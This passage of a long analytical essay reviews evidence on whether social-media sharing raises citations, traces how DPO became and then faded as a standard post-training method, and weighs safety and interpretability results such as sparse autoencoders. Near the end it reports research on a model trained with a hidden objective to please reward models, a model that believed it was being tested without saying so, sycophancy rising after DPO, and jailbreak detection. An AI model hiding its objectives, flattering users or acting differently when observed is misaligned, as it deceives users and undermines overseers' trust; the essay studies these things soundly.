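In 2020, Luc and colleagues reported a much bigger effect from their thoracic surgery trial than the one in the table. After a year, tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations and controls 0.7. The abstract, which 1cademy (2020) reproduces, gives an odds ratio of 9.50 for tweeting, with an interval from 3.30 to 27.35.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, asked for the tweeting study's data and was refused. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), he pointed out that the paper didn't name its source of citations and that an odds ratio makes little sense for citation counts. He then rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier article. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020), the 112 "original scientific articles" included 3 reviews and 16 editorials. About 2.4 years after publication, the tweeted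 papers averaged 5.5 citations and the controls 4.9.

Luc and two co-authors replied that their data were their "intellectual property" and that results at one year needn't match results at 2.4 years. The second point is true in principle, since the controls could have caught up. But Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, counted citations year by year and found no year in which the tweeted papers did better. Both groups averaged 1.5 citations in the first year. Trevor Branch, who later published the life sciences trial, commented that choosing a different date can't reconcile these figures with averages of 3.1 and 0.7. Citations only accumulate, so the tweeted group could have reached 3.1 only later, and the control group could have been at 0.7 only earlier. A different citation database might explain some of the discrepancy, but hardly all of it.

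The trial itself spread widely on social media. Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, lists 10,035 X users who shared it.

The cardiology trial had a less dramatic problem, which was its choice of statistical model. Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues first reported that tweeting raised citations by 43%, then lowered the figure to 12% in the final paper, with an interval from 8% to 15%. They had used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Citations vary far more than that because a few papers collect very many, so the method gives intervals that are much too narrow. In *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, Davis (2022) reanalysed the data with a model that allows for the extra variation. The estimate was 13%, but the interval ran from −5% to 33%. In an earlier Scholarly Kitchen post, *fill in the blank leads to more citations*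 (2022), Davis had calculated that the trial had only a 15% chance of detecting a gain of one citation per paper, and that a good trial would need about 6,700 papers.

A small gain in citations fits these trials at least as well as no gain does, although people often summarise them as showing that tweeting has no effect. Five of the six estimates in the table are positive, and most are close to 12%. Pooling the five Twitter or general social media trials, without the much more intensive headache campaign, gives a gain of about 10%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 23%. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation relies on rounded p-values and the trials promoted papers in different ways. A gain of 70%, the gap between AK's papers and their matches, does not fit the trials.

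### Publicity by accident

*Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (Antonoyiannakis, 2021) reviews several accidents that provide some of the best evidence that exposure raises citations. Medical papers covered by the *New York Times* received more citations than similar papers. During a 1978 strike, however, the newspaper produced a limited edition that it didn't sell to the public, and the papers covered in that edition gained no advantage. The journalists presumably chose papers as they always had, which suggests that the extra citations came from people reading the coverage.

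A second case, the daily list of new papers that arXiv sends to researchers, is closer to a curator's feed. Its readers are specialists looking for something new to read, as many of AK's followers probably are. Astrophysics papers near the top of the list collect more citations. Some authors time their submissions to get a top position, and they may do this with their best work. But papers that landed there by accident also gained citations, although fewer than papers whose authors had aimed for the top. Two later researchers found the same pattern in astrophysics and in theoretical particle physics.

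Antonoyiannakis also did a study of his own, on papers in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal. Editors and journalists highlight some of its papers in different ways and for different reasons. For papers from 2008 to 2012, he used regression to estimate how many extra citations went with each kind of highlight:

| Highlight | Why a paper gets it | Extra citations in five years |
|---|---|---|
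| Viewpoint | Importance, after advice from outside experts | 44.3 |
| Research Highlight in *Nature* | Choice of another journal's editors | 24.8 |
| Editors' Suggestion | Importance, interest and clear writing | 15.7 |
| Synopsis | Newsworthy, often elegant or fun | 8.6 |
| Journal cover | A beautiful figure | 7.5 |
| Focus story | Interest to readers outside physics | 2.4 (not significant) |

Papers that experts had vetted more carefully for importance tended to gather more citations. Editors choose covers mainly for looks, so the 7.5 extra citations for cover papers are a crude estimate of what visibility adds by itself. That is about a sixth of the figure for Viewpoints. Antonoyiannakis concludes that publicity alone helps a little and that most of the advantage comes from the judgment used to select the papers.

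That seems broadly right, but the comparison is imperfect. A Viewpoint is an expert's article explaining why a paper matters, so it may persuade more readers to cite the paper than a picture on a cover does. Better publicity could therefore explain some of the gap between 7.5 and 44.3. Antonoyiannakis also works for the society that publishes both the journal and the Viewpoints. His data still count against the last part of premise 4, "whatever the paper's quality", at least when informed editors choose the papers. They are weaker evidence about accounts that post a paper within a day of its release.

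### Economists, weekends and fame

Chan, Önder and colleagues (2023), in *Twitter and citations*, tried to use the timing of columns on VoxEU, a website where economists briefly summarise their research, as a substitute for randomly assigning tweets. People may tweet more or less about a column that appears at the weekend or in summer, but the timing shouldn't otherwise affect citations of the journal article that follows. If so, differences in tweeting caused by timing are effectively random, and any matching difference in citations is an effect of Twitter.

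With this method, they estimated that at least one tweet about a column raised citations of the article by 16% in a sample of 1,252 articles. When they compared only Saturdays with Mondays, in a sample of 666 articles, the estimate was 25%. The 95% intervals are about −2% to 35% and −2% to 51%, so neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

If a column's timing changes tweeting and tweeting changes citations, timing should be correlated with citations. Chan and colleagues report no such correlation and take this as a sign that the method is sound. But the method uses that correlation to estimate the effect of tweeting, so if the correlation were really zero, the estimated effect would be zero too.

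In *Do Twitter's Science Stars Get a Citation Premium?*, Lessmann and Önder (2023) present the earlier study's result as causal, writing that engagement with a "working paper" leads to up to 25% more citations. They omit the interval, and the tweets in the earlier study were about columns, not working papers. Önder worked on both studies, so even an author's summary of their own work can differ from the original.

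In their new study, Lessmann and Önder tested the effect of fame by comparing 13 scientists on a 2014 list of Twitter's "science stars" with 20 of their co-authors. They used papers on subjects related to COVID-19 that were published years before the pandemic. When the pandemic began, the stars' lead in citations on these papers grew. The papers hadn't changed, so the most likely cause was that people were paying more attention to the stars. The gain seems to have been about 7%, with an interval from roughly 0% to 15%. Lessmann and Önder report it as 1.07 extra citations per paper per year, apparently by mistake. Their regression predicts the logarithm of citations, so its coefficient of 0.071 converts to a ratio of 1.07. The result is suggestive at best because the study included so few scientists.

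Schwarz and Streyczek (2025) studied 17,000 economists and estimated that using Twitter leads the average user to write roughly one more paper every 2.2 years. Users' individual papers received slightly fewer citations, which is evidence against Twitter use being a strong way to promote each paper.

### How the results could fit together

Audience size is the simplest explanation for the difference between AK's 70% and the trials' 10%. Each tweet by Branch and colleagues sent an average of 18 people to the paper. If one in 50 of them cited it, which is a guess, a tweet would add about 0.4 citations, or 3% of the controls' average on Google Scholar. At the same rate, an account that sent 500 researchers to a paper would add ten citations, which equals the gap in median citations between AK's papers and their matches. Weissburg and colleagues don't report clicks, but they write that the curators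 they studied had many more followers than the accounts in earlier studies.

The effect of sharing a paper also depends on who follows the account. Branch and colleagues note that accounts with more than 10,000 followers usually have as many followers from the general public as from science, and members of the public rarely write papers. AK posts little except new research, so researchers probably make up more of the account's following.

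Machine learning research also moves faster than research in ecology or surgery. In Branch and colleagues' journals, almost no paper had any citations in its first few months. When hundreds of groups work on similar methods and cite one another's preprints, a paper that people notice in its first week may become the standard citation for an idea before competing papers are known.

Showing how popular a paper is could add to its early lead. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) asked AI agents to choose which of 114 economics papers to read in full, based on their titles and abstracts. In one experiment, agents could also see how many earlier agents had chosen each paper, and Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five fake selections at the start. Later agents chose those papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for papers without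 the head start (a difference of 45.6 points, 95% interval 41.2 to 49.9). All the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were choosing papers to read, not to cite. Researchers may be less easily influenced, but more of them now use AI agents to search the literature, and agents that can see upvotes or download counts might respond similarly.

These arguments make a larger effect in machine learning plausible, but they don't establish one. The hidden differences in Weissburg and colleagues' data would also produce a large citation gap. The curators probably cause some extra citations, but fewer than the ratios of 1.7 and 2.6 suggest.

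A curator could test this by choosing twice as many papers as usual and posting a random half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% gain, the trial would need about 800 posted papers and 800 held back, assuming the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.3 across papers. AK posted about 155 papers a month during the years that Weissburg and colleagues studied. At that rate, posting the papers would take about five months, followed by perhaps a year of waiting for citations.

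### Weak papers and alignment papers

Premise 4 would be most worrying if sharing helped weak papers as much as strong ones. Weissburg and colleagues write that sharing does most for papers with fewer citations, because the gap between shared and unshared papers was 19 percentage points at the median and only 9 at the top tenth. Measured as a ratio, though, the association is stronger among the most cited papers. If half of the papers in the sample were shared, a 19-point gap means that 59.5% of shared papers and 40.5% of unshared ones were above the median, a ratio of about 1.5. A 9-point gap means that 14.5% and 5.5% were in the top tenth, a ratio of 2.6.

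Neither calculation reveals much about weak papers, because a paper's citation count doesn't establish whether it is sound. A better test would divide the 939 pairs with review scores into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and compare the citation gap in each. Weissburg and colleagues already have the data for this. If the gap were as large among the low-scoring pairs, that would support the idea that sharing helps papers regardless of quality, although hype could still explain some of the gap.

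No one seems to have estimated the effect of sharing on alignment papers, or run a causal study of Hugging Face's Daily Papers. Alignment research is a small field, so a single channel can reach much of it. In 2019, Shah estimated that the whole field had 100 to 200 researchers, and about 100 people followed a link in a typical issue of his newsletter. A tweet in Branch and colleagues' trial brought 18 readers, many of them probably not scientists. Those 100 people had several links to choose from and weren't all researchers, but a mention in the newsletter could still have reached a far larger share of the people who might cite a paper than a tweet did. Citation counts would miss part of the effect, because much of the field's discussion takes place on forums such as LessWrong, where a link to a paper doesn't count as a citation.

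## How a method becomes standard practice: the case of DPO

The experiments on tweeting counted citations, but under premise 4, coverage also raises adoption, meaning the use of a method in training recipes, software defaults or released models. A researcher can cite DPO to criticise it without adopting it, and a newsletter writer can praise it without ever training a model. A company can also train all its models with DPO without disclosing it.

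There are several ways to measure adoption, all of them flawed. The main training libraries show which methods are available and which are the default, but a library may offer methods that hardly anyone uses. Published recipes list each stage of training, but the companies with the strongest models publish the least. Model cards, the descriptions that developers post alongside their models, cover many more projects, but counting them gives a student's experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. The share of papers that mention a method is easy to calculate, but it includes papers that use the method only as a baseline.

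The best records of DPO's adoption are the published recipes and the accounts by Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook. Lambert worked on the first two widely noticed DPO models and on one of the later comparisons with PPO, and he covered the debate in his newsletter, Interconnects.

### What the DPO paper measured

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, released on 29 May 2023, began with the goal that RLHF already had. The model should earn a high reward *r* without drifting far from a reference model, and a setting called β controls the penalty for drifting. The best possible model under this goal has a known form:

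$$p(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here, for a given prompt, *q(y)* is the probability that the reference model gives the answer *y*, *p(y)* is the best model's probability of giving it, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. *Z* is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

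$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{Z\,p(y)}{q(y)}$$

In the usual statistical model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt have the same *Z*, so it cancels out. Developers can therefore train on the preference pairs directly, by minimising

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)} - \ln\frac{p(l)}{q(l)}\right]\right)$$

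where *w* is the preferred answer, *l* is the rejected one, *p* now belongs to the model in training, and σ turns any number into a probability. The language model doesn't have to write new answers during training, as it does with PPO.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same amount of drift from the starting model, even when PPO could use the true reward.

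The second task was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. In an unpaired comparison, a four-point gap exceeds the margin of error only with at least about 1,150 prompts, and the paper's main text doesn't give the number used. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

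People who compared the Reddit summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. If the 272 respondents gave one independent judgment each, the margin of error is about six points, so the preference is probably real. DPO won 54% of GPT-4's comparisons when the prompt included conciseness as a criterion alongside overall quality, but 47% when quality was the only criterion. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's judgments closer to people's.

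For its third task, dialogue, the DPO paper had no working PPO model to compare with. A downloaded PPO model did no better than a base model without fine-tuning. As a "rough proxy" for PPO, the paper used a model that wrote 128 answers for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this proxy or better.

"Direct Preference Optimization" made a fairly modest overall claim, that DPO was much simpler than existing methods and "at least as effective" on models with up to 6 billion parameters. The paper left larger models to future work.

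### The wait for a popular DPO model

*Life after DPO*, a Stanford lecture (Lambert, 2024), puts the gap between the DPO paper and the first well-known DPO models at "4+ months". People spent much of that time looking for settings that worked. The successful models used a learning rate of 0.0000005, about 600 times lower than the usual default of 0.0003. They also used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4, which only came out in fall 2023. *Lecture 6*, from a later course by Lambert, likewise says that people needed until about then to find the right data and settings.

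The first DPO model to attract wide attention was Zephyr, which a team at Hugging Face released in October 2023. The team started from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). Zephyr scored 7.34 out of ten on MT-Bench, a benchmark graded by GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large and trained with RLHF, scored 6.86.

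Zephyr showed that DPO could produce a good chat model cheaply. It didn't show that DPO was better than PPO, because the PPO models it was compared with started from different models and used different data. In one experiment, even the benefit of DPO over ordinary training was unclear. One pass over the preference data raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, but the win rate on the original AlpacaEval rose only from 85.65% to 86.07%, a gain smaller than the standard errors of about 1.2 points. Tunstall and colleagues call this "a large increase in both benchmarks". The released model, trained for three passes, showed a clear gain, with a win rate of 90.60%.

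Tunstall and colleagues also warned that they hadn't considered safety. By calling the model "aligned" they meant that it was helpful and did what users asked. On ToxiGen, a test designed to provoke hateful text, Zephyr's output was toxic 64% of the time.

In November 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues released the Tülu 2 models with the paper *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They used DPO, citing "the simplicity of its implementation", to train a 70-billion-parameter model, the largest trained with DPO at that point. The training took about a week. The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, but its average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1, mainly because its score for answering questions in many languages dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues write in the introduction that DPO improves chat "without degrading model capabilities", though they discuss the multilingual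 loss later in the paper.

### Enthusiasm and caveats

Early accounts of DPO were often too careful to be called hype. One summary on a forum for alignment researchers reproduced the paper's figures and predicted that DPO would allow finer control over models than RLHF does. A commenter pointed out that nobody had tested whether DPO scaled better.

*RLHF without RL*, an ICLR Blogposts article for the machine learning conference, says in its introduction that DPO "seems to be here to stay". Much further down, it describes the original experiments as small and therefore "not very convincing". Both statements were fair, but a reader who stopped after the introduction would have seen only the first. The post also mentions that two training libraries, TRL and OpenRLHF, added DPO within months of the paper.

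When Tülu 2 came out, Interconnects' *RLHF progress* celebrated the result and explained that DPO added only four to six lines of code to existing training software, but it also gave reasons for doubt. GPT-4 had both rated the training data and judged the tests, which could favour the new models. Lambert hadn't heard of any commercial model trained with DPO and knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. He expected clear comparisons with PPO in six to twelve months.

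Two weeks later, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* carried the subtitle "We have more questions than answers." Lambert attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and careful settings, and wrote that it "seems to have been up to chance" that the breakthrough models used DPO. He also reported that the developers of Starling, a strong chat model, had found no significant gain from DPO in a preliminary test, and that researchers at Nvidia had found PPO slightly better. He called these results inconclusive too, partly because Nvidia had used a high learning rate for DPO.

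Interconnects lists eight contributions to the argument on X between 21 November and 2 December 2023, four of them from DPO's authors. But in the first, a professor objected that DPO was badly suited to initial training on real data, and in another, one of DPO's authors compared it with two variants and found them "all pretty similar". People who followed this debate closely had little reason to think that DPO had beaten PPO.

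### PPO's lead in the 2024 comparisons

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, April 2024) was the first large comparison of the two methods. It examined why DPO did so well in academic tests when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Part of the answer was that PPO is easy to do badly. On introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% before reinforcement learning and 18.0% after PPO with ordinary settings. With larger batches and two other changes, PPO raised the score to 44.4%. A researcher who tried PPO without these changes could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

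Xu and colleagues then compared tuned PPO with DPO. In general conversation, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the differences were far larger:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| DPO in repeated rounds, with new answers each time | 3.2% |
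| PPO | 22.4% |

The zero result probably exaggerates DPO's weakness. The DPO model wrote "many meaningless code snippets", which looks more like a failed training run than DPO's best performance.

DPO can fail in this way because of its loss function. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain only one comparison, in which people preferred the first answer to the second. The loss depends on the ratio between those two answers' probabilities, so it reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero. The model could then give the third answer 90% of the time, even though nobody rated it. PPO is less likely to produce this result because the model writes its own answers during training and receives a penalty for answers the reference model would rarely give.

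According to the abstract, PPO can beat other methods "in all cases". PPO did beat ordinary DPO in every test. But when both methods started from Llama 2, DPO in repeated rounds produced safe answers 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO, though the DPO answers were much less helpful. On programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised training alone did slightly better than PPO.

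In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (June 2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a much smaller lead. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on the same five datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO won on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The 95% interval, calculated from the five differences, runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points. PPO did better in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (2.5).

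Choosing better data made more difference than choosing PPO over DPO. With DPO, average scores ranged from 54.7 on the worst of the five datasets to 61.0 on the best, a gap nine times PPO's average lead. PPO also took much more compute to run, although Ivison and colleagues didn't measure how much.

The paper's abstract gives PPO's advantage as "up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains". Both figures are best cases. A later sentence about a model based on Llama 3 refers to "DPO performing better than PPO", but the table shows PPO ahead by 64.9 to 64.1. Anyone who summarised the paper from that sentence would report the opposite of its main finding.

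### What developers use now

DPO kept spreading after these results. In his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert names Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant. He describes DPO as "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in the controlled comparisons, and says developers still use it because it is simple and lets them try out new data quickly.

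The larger change came from a new kind of reward. A program can check whether the answer to a maths problem or programming task is correct, so developers don't need a model of human preferences to score it. Training a model on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and many developers do it with GRPO or a variant. Xu and colleagues had already done something similar with PPO, rewarding the model for code that passed every test.

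In Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, the typical open recipe of 2024 consists of supervised training, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. Large-scale reinforcement learning became the centre of the recipe in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. In 2026, some developers began to train several specialist models and merge them into one. A review of published recipes by Interconnects and the developers' own reports give these stages:

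| Model | Date | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised training, DPO, verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Supervised training, reinforcement learning, then another round of both |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Supervised training, DPO, verifiable rewards |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Supervised training, reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Supervised training, three stages of reinforcement learning |
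| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | Supervised training, verifiable rewards |

Four of the six recipes list no DPO stage. The six are prominent recipes, not a random sample, so the proportion means little, but the direction agrees with the earlier figures from Hugging Face's Daily Papers, where GRPO overtook RLHF in early 2025. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its data has an answer a program can check, so a reward model was unnecessary and might have added noise.

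DPO was introduced as a replacement for reinforcement learning, but where it is still used, its role has changed. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses it to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team ran the same reinforcement learning stage on a model trained with DPO and on one trained without it, and the DPO-trained model did consistently better. In half of the preference pairs for Olmo 3's smaller model, the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The team assumed that the larger model would usually write the better answer, so these pairs were not judged.

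*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026, reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less of this behaviour than training only on the pairs from large and small models, so much of the problem may lie in the data.

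Much less is public about the leading closed models. Lambert and Timbers describe the closed recipes of 2024 as having many stages of RLHF. Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an interview with Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, presents PPO versus DPO as a 2023 debate and treats data quality as more important than the choice of optimisation method.

### Persuasion or price

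Two explanations could account for DPO's spread. Perhaps coverage persuaded people that DPO was better than PPO, or perhaps they used it because it was cheap, simple and good enough. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Coverage persuaded people | DPO was cheap and good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It spreads soon after the first enthusiastic accounts | It spreads once someone publishes settings that work |
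| Adopters | Mostly groups that rely on summaries | Groups with little money first, then anyone whose needs it meets |
| After the 2024 comparisons | Use falls among people who know the results | Use continues until another method offers a gain worth its cost |

The timing slightly favours the second explanation. People had been arguing about DPO since June 2023, but popular models appeared only after the Zephyr team had found a suitable learning rate and dataset. Excitement may still have been why people kept trying. Lambert wrote in November that "tons of parties wanted DPO to just work better". They wanted to avoid the trouble of training a reward model.

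The list of adopters is stronger evidence. The Hugging Face and Tülu teams trained models themselves and could judge DPO from their own results. Meta and Nvidia could afford their own comparisons. Nvidia's researchers had already published results slightly in favour of PPO, and the company still used DPO or a variant in Nemotron 4, so it is very unlikely that a newsletter had convinced them DPO was better.

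Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu and Olmo, led the June 2024 study that found PPO ahead of DPO by an average of 0.7 points. Five months later, the institute released Tülu 3 with a DPO stage, which it kept in Olmo 3. That choice makes sense if the institute decided PPO's advantage didn't justify the extra resources it requires, but not if it thought DPO scored higher.

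When developers moved away from DPO, they adopted verifiable rewards, which offered much larger gains in maths and programming, rather than returning to classic RLHF with PPO. This also fits the second explanation.

Low cost alone can't explain why DPO became standard. SLiC-HF, another method that avoids reinforcement learning, came out shortly before DPO and never caught on, which Lambert attributes to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". If two methods are both cheap to run, attention may decide which one people try first. Coverage probably helped DPO by drawing that attention and by making its simplicity widely known. But the belief that coverage spread was mostly correct, since DPO was much easier to use than PPO and nearly as good for chat.

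Coverage could have more influence on the choice among DPO variants, which cost about the same and mostly performed alike in controlled tests. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, call the variants of 2023 and 2024 an "algorithm zoo". A large laboratory can try several of them on its own data. A small company may have the budget for only one training run, and an AI agent may follow an instruction file like the one that described SimPO as the best performer. Neither would find out how well the alternatives could have worked. They lose little when the methods are nearly equal. But if they had chosen DPO for difficult programming tasks because of its results in chat, they could have ended up with a worse model than they started with, as Xu and colleagues did.

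## Safety results: narrow tests and broad reports

An engineer who wants to know whether DPO's success in chat extends to programming can test it on programming problems. Safety researchers often can't test the situations they care about most, such as an AI agent sabotaging its employer, because they can't let those situations happen. They test models on substitutes instead, and other people then report the results.

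### Large effects on narrow tests

A result with a small margin may be just noise. When a report overstates a result's scope, the effect is real and often very large, but the report applies it to cases the test didn't cover.

Suppose the scenarios in a safety test represent a share *w* of the situations in which people will use a model. The model's overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$w\,p_{\text{tested}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{untested}}$$

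If the model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour in the tested situations is below about 0.3%. The trials give them no direct evidence about untested situations, and *w* is tiny for a test built from a few fictional stories. They need some reason to think that the good behaviour carries over, and the best one is usually that the model also behaves well on tests that don't resemble its training.

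### The Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite each list as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. For activations *x*, it computes the strength *f* of each feature and then a reconstruction:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c$$

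ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network switch most features off. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstructions, and the sum penalises using many features at once. Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

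In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, deception and errors in code. The bridge feature responded to text in several languages and to pictures. When they forced its activation to ten times the usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

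Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that if you ask this version how to spend $10, it recommends driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

This is good evidence that the feature represents the bridge and affects what the model writes. The work also showed that a method developed on tiny models could find recognisable concepts in a commercial one. But Templeton and colleagues didn't show that the features could make a model safer. They warned against reading too much into a deception feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. They also called the work preliminary and said their dictionaries were incomplete. Anthropic labelled the public version "a research demonstration only".

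Outside writers mostly repeated the findings but left out the warnings. Willison, in a short post also called *Scaling Monosemanticity*, wrote that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". About two-thirds of the features in the largest dictionary never activated on a large sample of text. That left some 12 million in use, and nobody could have inspected more than a small fraction of them. "Understandable" is an extrapolation from the ones people inspected. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a forum post, opens by saying Anthropic "has identified" how the model represents millions of concepts, which makes the labels sound settled.

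LabIndex's aggregator entry for *Scaling Monosemanticity* widens the scope further, crediting the paper with having "demonstrated that mechanistic interpretability can scale to production models". Mechanistic interpretability is the whole field of working out how neural networks compute their outputs, but Templeton and colleagues scaled up one technique on one layer. United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* moves from the features to the prospect of systems "aligned with ethical standards and safety protocols". It presents this as a hope, but the paper's experiments did not test it.

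UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) says that Templeton and colleagues present the technique as "super important to guarantee safety", a stronger claim than they made. The lab also worries that someone could use the technique to make a model favour a politician.

Two pieces were more careful. *Anthropic announces interpretability advances*, a forum post, argues that the features could help people monitor a model for topics such as bioweapons, but says it is "not clear" how this would generalise to much more capable AI. FeedBagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026) says that "significant limitations remain". It summarises a version of the paper that reached arXiv in May 2026, when the research was two years old and other teams had already put the method through much harder tests.

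### Comparisons with simpler tools

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools couldn't. Their test task was detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The simpler tool was a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and flags a request if the weighted sum of its activations is high enough.

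The competing probes could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. Smith and colleagues had hoped this would help, because a probe with few features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The linear probe was almost perfect. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The linear probe also got worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information necessary for the task.

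Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a single task, which is also a narrow test, and wrote that the result was "not enough to pivot" on its own. They cut back their work on the method because several other teams had also reported failures, and because successes against good baselines were rare and mostly came from contrived settings. They speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but said they were not calling them useless. For instance, the method had helped them find misleading formatting differences in their own data.

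*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached similar conclusions. Even where sparse autoencoders seemed promising, such as in spotting poor datasets, simple baselines performed about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it was "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once it found a strong baseline. Two members of this team also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

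*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder than artificial data, but this is a poor result for a method meant to find features.

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find features nobody has thought to label, which a linear probe can't do. In an experiment described by the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users disliked it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Two teams used sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to the hidden objective, but a third team found the objective without them by searching the training data. Sparse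 autoencoders helped with exploration, but the experiment doesn't show that they were necessary.

In 2026 the method is one tool among several. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of early results meant to be read like remarks at a lab meeting, still calls it "a valuable tool". Its outputs are hard to read without expertise, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for some purposes, in which one model translates activations into English and another tries to recover the activations from the translation. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

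Both large interpretability teams have also lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety within 18 months.

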